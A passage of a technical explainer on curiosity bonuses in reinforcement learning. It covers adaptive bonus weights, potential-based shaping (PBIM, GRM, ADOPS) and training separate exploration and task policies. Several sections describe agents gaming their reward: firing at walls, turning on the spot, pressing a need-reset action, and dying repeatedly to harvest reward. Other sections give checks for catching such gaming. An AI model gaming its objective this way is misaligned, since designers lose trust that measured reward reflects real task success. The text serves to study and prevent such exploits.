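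Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with five fixed weights on five small grid tasks, using ICM's bonus. ACWI learned faster and more consistently on four of the tasks, including one where the agent had to find a key and open a door. In the fifth, a large empty room, the agent reached the goal so rarely that the network had nothing to learn from, and ACWI behaved like a fixed weight.

The comparison may be unfair. The fixed weights ranged from 0.1 to 2, but Nguyen and Nguyen set c to 0.001, so ACWI's total weight was never above 0.002. Their formula for the fixed weights doesn't include c. If they followed it, ACWI's weight was at least 50 times smaller than the smallest fixed weight, and a fixed weight of 0.001 might have done just as well.

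Correlation can also cause the network to set the weight badly. Task returns are highest just before the goal, so states near the goal may get a high weight even if exploring there achieves nothing. A distracting screen on the way to the goal could get a high weight too.

Other recent methods adjust balances other than the one between bonus and task reward. *SuS* (2026) learns how to weight two bonuses against each other, which doesn't settle how large their sum should be relative to task reward. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides exploration among a team's agents according to how informative each agent's bonus is. It argues that EIPO and its successors don't address this division.

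Of the three methods, EIPO has by far the broadest evidence with a curiosity bonus, and it is the only one with a reference policy designed to detect when curiosity is reducing the agent's task reward. But EIPO and HEPO both have to train two policies, and Lee and colleagues expect the memory this requires to be a problem for large language models, whereas ACWI adds only a small network.

All three methods adjust the weight using task reward, so they cannot correct a bad starting weight until the agent has found some reward. This can take a long time in tasks with very rare rewards, which are the main reason to use a bonus. It is therefore still worth trying several starting weights, each about ten times the last, and comparing the trained agents on task reward alone.

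## Catching agents that exploit the bonus

Even with a sensible weight on the bonus, an agent may learn to produce it without exploring. Unlike an agent distracted from its task by something in the environment, such as a screen showing static, this agent creates the novelty or surprise itself. It repeats whatever keeps producing the bonus, as the agents that moved back and forth between two rooms did. This is harder for a designer to fix, because removing an action the agent needs is harder than removing a TV from a maze.

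### Firing at walls

Savinov and colleagues trained agents in three-dimensional mazes whose layout and wall textures changed every episode. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. The standard actions in these mazes include firing a gadget, which doesn't help agents find the goal. Agents with the ICM bonus learned to fire it until they ran out of ammunition.

Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent could in theory predict the effect of a shot, but that this apparently takes more knowledge of physics than a standard agent has. The prediction error therefore stays high, as it does with noise, but because of a weak model rather than randomness. Savinov and colleagues' episodic bonus avoids the problem because the view after a shot is only one step away from the view before it, so it doesn't count as new.

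They also removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze the agents covered, first with the firing action and then without it. The scores are proportional to the number of grid squares visited.

| Bonus | With firing | Without firing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 217 |
| ICM | 72 | 87 |
| Episodic bonus | 475 | 492 |
| Direct reward for covering ground | 796 | 795 |

An agent with neither task reward nor bonus, and so nothing to learn from, covered more than twice as much ground as the agent with ICM. Removing the firing action hardly helped. In the videos, the ICM agents then got stuck near walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement changes the view most when the agent is close to a wall. Their coverage rose early in training before it fell, so an early check would have looked encouraging.

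### Turning on the spot and watching flowers

An agent can also exploit the bonus through an ordinary action that it needs for the task. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) studied a chain of rooms with closed doors, where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, it sees things that weren't in its previous observation, so ICM's model can't predict them however long it trains. ICM's features don't filter this out, because the layout of the room helps the inverse model recognize a turn.

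Blad and colleagues compared ICM with a bonus that measures how strongly an observation affects the weights that recent training has been changing consistently. Noise pushes the weights in inconsistent directions, so it produces a smaller bonus. Compared with agents using the new bonus, ICM agents got a larger share of their bonus from turning. They also turned more and moved forward less, and the difference grew with the number of rooms. ICM still helped with three or four rooms but was hardly better than no bonus with six, where agents with the new bonus still solved the task.

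Novelty bonuses have a similar weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* with a bonus for any screen that didn't closely match a stored one. The agent quickly left its starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and walking characters. A scene with ten moving elements that each have four positions can produce about a million different screens.

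Whidden found the cause by looking at where the agent was stuck, and solved the problem by raising the threshold for novelty. The case is closer to distraction than to exploitation, since the agent didn't create the animations. With a higher threshold, however, the agent may get no bonus for small changes that matter, such as a door opening.

### Why a cap on the bonus is not enough

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether exploiting a bonus is pointless when the agent can earn only a limited amount of it. The bonus is based on three needs: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows slowly and falls when the agent does the corresponding activity. The bonus at each step is the fall in D, the sum of the squared needs. The total bonus over an episode is therefore D at the start minus D at the end,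 which can't exceed 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that reset all three needs to zero. In a grid where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, PPO solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to none.

Metoyer tentatively attributes this failure to PPO not learning the task, rather than to it learning to tamper with its bonus. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found a route to the goal worth at least 1.46 in every one, counting both task reward and bonus. The failing agents earned about 0.7, so unlike watching static in the earlier maze example, their behavior wasn't the best policy under the mixed objective. Their actions stayed close to random, and they used the reset action on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a fully random agent.

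One likely reason is that after a reset, picking up the key relieves almost no need, so the bonus no longer guides the agent towards the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with no bonus solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with a resettable bonus under the same settings. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success to 20 of 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3 of 20.

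With other bonuses, the best policy is to skip useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring at an unknown time or never. The agent can inspect the machine on its first move, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently turns off a display. If the agent doesn't inspect it, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already knows.

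Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes a particular count bonus skips the inspection if the agent collects the bonus for at least 64 steps. The same is true of a surprise bonus at any discount factor. These proofs concern the best policies, which a trained agent may not find. Viteri and colleagues also show that total undiscounted information gain doesn't have this flaw when the number of possible worlds is finite.

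### Jumping over skulls

In their RND experiments, Burda and colleagues noticed that agents often began playing with dangerous objects once they had collected all the task reward they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in *Pitfall!* behaved similarly.

Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The RND predictor would then have had little training on them, so its error would stay high. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with a recording of the bonus during one episode, in which many of the peaks occurred when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

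By the time the agent started jumping over the skull, it had not learned any way to get more task reward, so its actions differed only in the bonus they earned. Jumping also risked little because of how training treated death.

### Loopholes at the end of an episode

A designer has to decide whether the agent's future bonus stops when an episode ends. If it does, the sign of the bonus affects how long the agent tries to survive. Savinov and colleagues use the bonus α(β − C). Suppose α is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent is in a familiar area where the similarity C is 0.9. If β is 1, each step gives a bonus of 0.1, and staying there forever is worth 10. If β is 0.5, each step gives −0.4, and staying is worth −40, so the agent would do better to die immediately. Savinov and colleagues recommend a β of 0.5 for episodes of fixed length and 1 for episodes that can end early.

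If the bonus is always positive and reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent may earn more by staying away from the goal.

Stopping the bonus at death can also make the bonus look more effective than it is, because this rewards survival, which is part of the task in games such as *Breakout*. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues therefore let the bonus continue into the next episode. The agent then treats death as an ordinary transition and avoids it only if what follows earns little bonus.

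Having to replay familiar ground can be a weak deterrent to dying. Suppose an agent returns to an interesting place 20 steps after dying and earns no bonus on the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the delay reduces the value of its future bonus by about 18%. If death ended the bonus, the agent would lose all of it. Burda and colleagues wanted the loss from dying to be small, because otherwise an agent might never attempt a risky jump to a possible secret room. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND agents whose bonus continued after death explored more rooms than agents whose bonus stopped, although their average scores were similar.

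Letting the task reward continue after death creates a different loophole. Suppose a reward of 1 lies 10 steps from the start, and the agent can die two steps later and begin again. With γ at 0.99, repeating this loop is worth about 8.0, while playing on, with another reward every 100 steps, is worth about 1.4, so the agent would do best to die repeatedly.

If the task reward stops counting at death, the loop is worth 0.91 and playing on is better. Burda and colleagues raised the possibility of such a loop but did not report an agent that used it. Their main RND agents keep counting the bonus after death but not the task reward, which requires a separate value estimate for each.

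### The argument that curiosity leads to traps

A state can be rare in the agent's experience because the agent hasn't explored it yet or because the agent has learned to avoid it for a good reason. A novelty bonus is equally high in both cases, so it can reward the agent for returning to a dangerous state. This matters more for a robot, which may be wrecked by a fall down the stairs, than for an agent in a video game, which gets another life.

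Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general result about this danger in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider an asymptotically optimal agent, whose expected reward eventually approaches the best it can still achieve from wherever it is. This must hold in every computable environment, which is roughly any environment a computer program could simulate. The environment never restarts, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the agent cannot secure near-maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption.

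The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to jump off a ledge, but stops trying after ten jumps.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh jump, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never jumps an eleventh time, so it can't tell the two environments apart. If it were in the second one, it would miss the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
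4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything that it keeps getting the chance to try. If one of these things destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, it survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that is below 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it approaches zero.

The agent avoids destruction only if it stops getting chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent in the real world that has no way of destroying itself can't do much else. They accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which isn't limited by being unable to destroy itself.

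A better curiosity bonus doesn't remove the problem. BayesExp and Inq, two of the agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, explore to gain information. Seeking information may keep an agent away from a noisy TV, but it can also draw the agent to dangerous places where there is a lot to learn, such as the edge of a cliff. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version of the theorem for agents that, like BayesExp, reach the optimum only on average over time.

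The most important reply is that an agent can be useful without meeting such a strict standard, and Cohen and colleagues give an example. The first of two buttons always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With γ at 0.9, trying the second button at the start raises the expected reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring. It may be wrong, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

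The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent could work safely for years before anything went wrong. It doesn't apply to ordinary Atari training either, because the game restarts. Many theoretical guarantees assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps by definition. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

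They propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to gain more information. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. However, its exploration is only as safe as the mentor, and it may never find a strategy much better than the mentor's. Other precautions include exploring in a simulation and taking only actions that the agent can probably reverse.

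Most curiosity bonuses come with no guarantee of optimality, so the theorem doesn't imply that a typical RND agent will destroy itself. But these bonuses also don't protect the agent from traps.

### How to monitor an agent for exploitation

The first check is to log the task reward and the bonus separately during training. If the bonus stays high while the task reward stays flat, the agent may have found an exploit. The designer should log the bonus before any rescaling, because rescaling can hide whether the bonus is fading.

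Totals can still mislead. In Metoyer's experiments, agents with the reset action earned a bonus of 0.71 to 0.74 per episode, which falls within the 0.56 to 0.74 range earned in settings where every run solved the task. Agents that start jumping over skulls after collecting their usual score won't show up in the log either. It helps to add a measure that the bonus doesn't affect, such as the area covered, and to record which actions earn the bonus, as Blad and colleagues did for turning.

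The second check is to evaluate the agent with the bonus off. In most methods the bonus affects only training, so the designer runs the trained policy in new episodes, counts only task reward, and compares the result with that of an agent trained without a bonus. If the agent also uses the bonus to choose its actions, the designer has to switch that off too.

Comparing scores with and without the bonus would have missed the wall-firing. In Savinov and colleagues' harder maze without doors, agents with ICM averaged 11.2 points and agents without a bonus averaged 8.6, so the bonus appeared to help. Only the comparison with agents using their episodic bonus, which averaged 24.7, showed how much better an agent could do. A good score also doesn't show that the agent behaves safely.

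The third check is to look at the states with the highest bonus, preferably on video. A single peak is often legitimate. In the RND recording, the largest peak came when the agent first picked up a torch. A state that keeps producing a bonus on later visits is more suspicious. The designer should also add up the bonus by place and by action, because sorting by the size of each bonus would miss an action like turning, which may produce little each time but happens constantly.

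Automatic labels need a comparison with random behaviour. Metoyer labelled any agent that pressed the reset action more than five times per episode as stuck in a loop, and all 80 runs that included the action got this label. But a random agent would press it about 91 times in a full-length episode, so the label mostly reflected how long the episodes were. The number of presses per step was more informative.

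The fourth check is to remove the suspected source and retrain the agent with several random seeds. If performance recovers, as it did without Metoyer's reset action, the source was probably responsible. If it doesn't, the agent may have found another source, as the ICM agents did when they moved on from firing to textured walls. Removing an action can also change the task, for instance if the action is turning and the agent needs to turn. A small penalty for the action is an alternative, but Metoyer's results show that it is easy to set the penalty too low.

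Another option is to change the bonus. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports that converting bonuses into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged can prevent agents from exploiting them. However, this doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the best policy. In Metoyer's experiments, the best policy found the goal, but PPO still failed.

None of these checks reveals an exploit that doesn't exist in the training environment. The search in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* never included a reset action. Training agents with a reset action in the key-and-door task lowered their success rate, averaged over training, from 83% to 14%. A designer who expects the agent to meet new situations can test for this in advance by adding an easy way to produce the bonus and retraining.

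## Checking that the trained policy is still best for the task

An agent can pass all these checks and still settle on a policy that isn't the best one for its task. Let T(π) be the discounted task reward of a policy π, as before, and B(π) its discounted bonus. The mixed objective is then

J(π) = T(π) + λB(π)

and the question is whether every policy that maximizes J also maximizes T. The answer depends on whether the bonus fades, persists, or has a form that can't affect which policy is best.

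### When the bonus fades

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a guarantee for an algorithm with a count bonus, MBIE-EB. It applies to problems with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent always knows its state. For every state s and action a, the agent records the average reward R̂, how often each next state followed, and the number of tries, n. It then solves

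Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + β/√n(s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state)

for all states and actions at once, where β does the job of λ, and takes the action with the highest Q.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent makes no more than a bounded number of mistakes, however long it runs. A step counts as a mistake if the agent's policy at that moment is worth at least ε less than the best policy from its current state. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

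Strehl and Littman set out the argument for a close relative of MBIE-EB, called MBIE:

1. The agent is optimistic. With high probability, its value estimates are at least as high as the true values of the best policy.
2. If the estimate for its current policy is also accurate, the policy must be near-optimal.
3. If the estimate is much too high, the policy has a good chance of leading to an action that the agent has tried fewer than m times, where m is the number of tries needed for accurate estimates.
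4. The agent can have only m such tries per state and action, so it eventually runs out of them.

MBIE-EB stops updating its count for a state-action pair after m tries, so the bonus never falls below β/√m. The proof requires the bonus to become small but not to reach zero, and the remaining bonus is one reason the agent is only near-optimal.

The guarantee doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. An agent may behave well for a million steps, then reach a new region and start making mistakes again. The guarantee also compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current state. An agent stuck in a pit makes no mistakes by this definition, so the guarantee doesn't protect against traps.

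The limit can be very large. For MBIE, it is S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring constants and logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. In the 47-square maze with four actions, γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.1, that is about 6 × 10^14 steps, although an agent moving at random found the exit in 1,700. This is a worst-case figure, and real runs should need far fewer steps. But *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) points out that algorithms with such guarantees often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers have rarely published experiments with these algorithms, or have tuned their settings until the guarantee no longer applied.

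Most of the conditions fail for agents that use large neural networks. Screens rarely repeat, so the agent has to estimate its visit counts. It may not see everything that matters about its state. MBIE-EB recalculates every value whenever its model changes, but a network's values change gradually, so the agent may act on bonuses that have already shrunk. Designers also choose λ by trial and error instead of deriving it from a proof.

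Finite training is a further problem because, even with the information-gain bonuses of Caron and colleagues, the mixed objective converges to the task reward only in the limit, and a training run may stop long before that.

### When the bonus persists

Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two one-way corridors that lead to the same exit, which gives a reward of 1. The short corridor takes 10 steps and the long one 14. On the fifth step of the long corridor, the agent passes a screen of random static and gets a bonus of 1, every time. With γ at 0.95, the two routes have these values:

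| | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, T | 0.630 | 0.513 |
| Bonus, B | 0 | 0.815 |
| Mixed objective with λ at 0.1 | 0.630 | 0.595 |
| Mixed objective with λ at 0.2 | 0.630 | 0.676 |

The best policy changes once λ exceeds about 0.14, and further training doesn't change it back. If the bonus were instead 1/√n on the nth pass, the short corridor would be best again after 48 passes, even with λ = 1.

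This failure is easy to miss because the agent still reaches the exit in every episode, though it takes four more steps than necessary. To detect it, the designer has to compare the agent's step count or discounted task reward with that of a route known to be good.

The same thing happened in an experiment in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, where an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its bonus was α/n, where α is the weight and n is the number of times it has visited a square in the current episode. The count restarts with each episode, so the bonus never fades permanently. Waiting one step on a square delays the task reward, which lowers its value by at most 1 − γ, and earns a bonus of α/(n + 1). By this formula, with γ at 0.995 and α at 0.025, the agent gains by waiting for up to three extra steps on each new square. The trained agent averaged 62 steps per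 episode, when about 36 were enough. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.005, the agent never gains by waiting, and it took 37 steps, compared with 36 for an agent without a bonus.

A designer can rule out such a change by making λ small enough. If the bonus is between 0 and b at every step, λB(π) is at most λb/(1 − γ). When this is smaller than the gap in task reward between the best policy and the next best, the bonus can't change which policy is best. At the fork the gap is 0.117, so any λ below about 0.006 is safe. This limit is about 25 times lower than the actual threshold, and it is hard to use because the designer rarely knows the gap.

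When Malegaonkar and colleagues added the small rewards for re-entering familiar squares, they used a looser test. They checked that collecting those rewards forever would be worth only 0.156, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. A test like this rules out a policy that abandons the goal, but not necessarily one that takes a detour on the way there.

### Rewards that cancel out

Another approach is to give the extra reward a form that can't change the best policy at any weight. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced the standard one, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer picks any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

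F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + (γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their order stays the same.

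In the fork example, suppose Φ is 1 on the square with the screen and 0 everywhere else. The agent gets a bonus of 0.95 for stepping onto the square on its fifth move and a penalty of 1 for leaving on its sixth. After discounting, the bonus is 0.95⁴ × 0.95 and the penalty is 0.95⁵ × 1. These cancel exactly, so the long corridor no longer has an advantage.

The method also removes a loophole seen in an earlier experiment. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward on each lap. With a potential, the cyclist loses reward when it moves away from the goal.

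### What happens at the end of an episode

If an episode can end, γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer disappears, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. Suppose Φ is 1 at the bottom of a pit and 0 everywhere else, and the agent falls in on the fifth step, which ends the episode. The agent earns 0.95 for falling in, and no later step subtracts it. Discounted to the start, the fall is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, more than the 0.63 of the short corridor.

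In 2017, Marek Grześ proposed fixing this by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, so the agent gains nothing by falling into the pit. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* gives a more general condition, which is that the expected value of the terms left after the sum telescopes must not depend on the agent's current action.

### Why curiosity doesn't fit

In its original form, Φ gives each state a fixed number, but the novelty of a room depends on how often the agent has been there, and the ICM and RND bonuses depend on everything their networks have learned so far. If the potential changes over time, the sum still telescopes as long as the same amount that was added is later subtracted, but an ordinary curiosity bonus is never subtracted.

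Writing a bonus as a difference of potentials does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Any bonus can be written this way by setting Φ at each step to minus the discounted bonus still to come. The sum then telescopes to the total bonus, which depends on the agent's actions.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a method called PBIM, which gives the usual bonus until the last step of the episode and then subtracts the whole amount, increased to make up for discounting. The discounted bonuses and deduction add up to zero in every episode. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a deduction of about 2.7 on the last. The proof requires that a bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent takes later, which is true of ICM and RND.

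PBIM makes the start of an episode look good and the end look very bad, even if the goal is at the end. A variant reduces this effect by subtracting the average bonus at each step. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also introduces generalized reward matching (GRM), which subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. GRM is the same as PBIM when the delay is longer than the episode, and it cancels each bonus immediately when there is no delay.

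The table shows the results in the key-and-door task with γ at 0.995 and α at 0.025.

| Method | Training steps until it solved the task | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | 635 |
| Ordinary bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| PBIM | never | 635 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.2 million | 38 |
| GRM, delay of 10, average subtracted | 1.2 million | 38 |
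| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.9 million | 36 |
| GRM, delay of 1, average subtracted | 1.7 million | 38 |

GRM with a delay of 10 steps learned faster than the ordinary bonus and found a much shorter route. PBIM has the same theoretical guarantee, but it either failed or took 51 steps. GRM with a delay of 1 was sensitive to α, and never solved the task when α was 0.02 instead of 0.025.

In another test, an agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away. Agents without a bonus could learn this in about 500 episodes, while those with an RND bonus took about 4,000 to reach similar rewards. Only the agents without a bonus and those using GRM with a delay of 1 found the best route in all ten runs. The test was especially unfavorable to the ordinary bonus because the researchers deliberately slowed RND's learning to keep its bonus from fading.

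### Montezuma's Revenge again

These methods did much worse in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a harder environment, where Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them with an RND bonus in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. PBIM never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and at that length, with γ at 0.99, the deduction at the end is around 10^19. The policy collapsed almost immediately, and the agent stood still for the rest of training. Forbes and colleagues ran each version of PBIM only once, but given the size of the deduction, the failure is unlikely to have been bad luck.

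GRM worked best with a delay of 1, but it still scored significantly less than ordinary RND. The researchers also tried PIES, which reduced the weight of the bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. PIES did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the weight approached zero and never recovered, even though the agent trained on the task reward alone for the second half. Removing the bonus restores the right objective, but the agent can still lose what it has learned.

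### Whether a harmless bonus can still guide the agent

A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged can still make that policy much easier to find. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, although a designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent. With this potential, a step towards the exit in the 47-square maze from a square worth 0.9025 to one worth 0.95 earns 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.9025 = 0, and a step in the opposite direction earns about −0.09. The agent can tell which move is right without waiting for information from the exit.

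Shaping works this way because a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates, as Wiewiora proved in 2003. Those estimates give the agent a head start, and further experience corrects any errors in them.

The bonuses in PBIM and GRM add up to zero, so an agent with accurate value estimates would have no reason to seek novelty. They guide exploration only until the agent learns about the deductions that cancel them. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* says that the agent may learn to ignore the bonus before it has solved the task. Delaying the deduction further hides it for longer but also makes it larger.

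This may be why GRM fell short in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under GRM, the value function propagates the deduction back to earlier states along with the bonus, which would weaken deep exploration. Forbes and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

An ordinary bonus doesn't always have to be large to get an agent exploring. In Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible-path task with a small penalty for leaving the path, agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Agents with a bonus first reached it within 10,000 steps in the runs the paper lists. One bonus, NovelD, rewards moving to a less familiar state, but only on the first visit in an episode. It averaged 0.3 times the penalty per step, yet with the best memory network it worked as well as E3B, which averaged 2.6 times the penalty. But NovelD's bonus is concentrated on a few steps, so it may have exceeded the penalty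 on those steps.

### Correcting only the harmful part

Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, doesn't require the bonus to add up to the same amount for every action. It only has to preserve the distinction between actions that are good and bad for the task. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and compares each action with its current policy:

- If the action is worse for the task but the bonus makes it look at least as good overall, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
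- If the action is at least as good for the task but looks worse overall, ADOPS raises the bonus until the two are equal.
- Otherwise it leaves the bonus alone.

Suppose the agent at the fork currently takes the short corridor and λ is 0.2. The long corridor earns 0.513 in task reward and 0.163 in weighted bonus, a total of 0.676, compared with 0.630 for the short one. ADOPS deducts just over 0.046 from the long corridor's bonus, so the agent keeps most of that bonus but no longer prefers the long corridor.

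Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policies if the value estimates are accurate and training doesn't settle on a policy that a single obvious change would improve. Accurate estimates are hard to get while an agent is still exploring. In Deep Sea, each step right, towards the chest, has a small penalty. An agent that has never opened the chest doesn't know about its reward, so it would estimate that moving right is bad for the task. ADOPS would therefore reduce the bonus for moving right until the agent preferred to move left, and the agent might never find the chest.

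A variant called ADOPES avoids much of this problem by gradually increasing the correction from zero at the start of training to full strength at the end. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, all the versions of ADOPS ended with higher average scores than RND, but only ADOPES had a significant advantage (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method). The evidence is modest, especially since it comes from one game. The usual RND weight also seems to have been too high, because ADOPES learned faster when the researchers halved it. They didn't report how RND performed with the lower weight, which might have closed the gap.

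EIPO adjusts the bonus's weight when the bonus reduces the agent's task reward. It has no comparable guarantee, but far broader evidence supports it. A designer can also avoid the problem by training a separate policy on task reward alone.

### A task where the bonus is redundant

Malegaonkar and colleagues proved that in their sequence-repetition task, adding a bonus of any weight leaves the set of best policies unchanged, even without a correction. The agent sees ten symbols, one at a time, and then has to repeat them in reverse order. The first mistake ends the episode. The result holds for any bonus that is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed so far.

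The proof takes four steps:

1. The agent's actions don't affect what it sees. The symbols arrive on a fixed schedule, and the screen stays the same while the agent repeats them.
2. Its actions affect only how long the episode lasts, which depends on the number of correct symbols.
3. A longer episode contains everything in a shorter one plus some further steps. Since the bonus is never negative, more correct symbols never reduce the total bonus.
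4. More correct symbols always increase the task reward, so repeating the whole sequence is best for both.

If the agent gets its task reward only at the end of the episode, step 4 also requires γ to be above 0.9. Otherwise, the delay caused by one more correct symbol could reduce the return by more than the symbol adds. The experiments used a higher γ, and the bonuses changed success rates by at most 8 percentage points.

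The result covers E3B exactly. NovelD also depends on the next observation, so the proof holds for it only up to one small extra reward.

This proposition depends on features that few tasks share. The bonus is safe because the agent has nothing to explore, which also makes the bonus useless. At the fork, the agent's choice of corridor determines whether it sees the screen. The sign of the bonus also matters, because a negative bonus could make a deliberate early mistake worthwhile. In the memory task, a successful episode is also the longest possible one, whereas reaching the exit of a maze usually ends the episode early.

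## Training separate policies for exploring and for the task

A curiosity bonus is harmless in few tasks, and corrections that cancel it tend to weaken exploration. Another remedy is to train an exploration policy and a task policy, and deploy only the task policy. The exploration policy receives the bonus and gathers the data. The task policy learns from that data using only task reward, so the bonus is never part of its objective, however large or persistent it is.

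At the fork between the two corridors, with λ at 0.2, the exploration policy comes to prefer the long corridor because of the screen of static. The task policy's estimates leave out the bonus, so it correctly takes the short corridor. But it can learn to do this only if the exploration policy sometimes takes the short corridor too. Training one policy on another's data, known as off-policy learning, causes other problems.

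### The training loop

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train both policies at once:

1. The exploration policy chooses an action.
2. The agent stores the state, the action, the task reward and the next state, but not the bonus.
3. It updates the exploration policy on task reward plus λ times the bonus.
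4. After a fixed number of steps, it updates the task policy on the stored data, using task reward alone.
5. To measure progress, the designer runs the task policy by itself in separate episodes.

They tested this in Deep Sea and in a new task, Hallway. In Deep Sea, the reward lies in the far corner of the grid, so exploring and doing the task take the agent in the same direction. In Hallway, the two can conflict. The goal is partway along a corridor, and the agent earns 1 when it first arrives and another 1 for every ten steps it stays. But it can also earn curiosity bonuses by leaving the goal to visit new squares beyond it.

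The table shows returns averaged over all of training, with a count bonus, λ = 1 and five runs per method. A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, trained the exploration policy in every pair.

| Agent | Deep Sea, 14 rows | Deep Sea, 20 rows | Deep Sea, 24 rows | Hallway, goal 20 squares away | Hallway, goal 30 squares away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, no bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
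| One policy, with bonus | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Two policies, task policy uses A2C | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Two policies, task policy uses PPO | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Two policies, task policy uses DQN | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.12 | −0.10 |

The results are mixed. With 20 rows, the single policy with a bonus beat every pair, but with 24 rows, two of the pairs did far better. In the longer Hallway, every agent with a count bonus did worse than the agent without one. Schäfer and colleagues report that some pairs needed up to 40% fewer episodes to reach high returns, but only in a few of the harder tasks.

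There is better evidence that separation makes the bonus weight less critical. Schäfer and colleagues tried nine weights from 0.01 to 100. In the ten-row Deep Sea, policy pairs whose task policy used A2C or DQN came close to the best possible return with almost every weight. But in Hallway, no method learned much with a very large or very small weight. Even with separate policies, the weight affects which data the task policy gets, though not what that policy is trained to do.

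### Letting both policies choose the action

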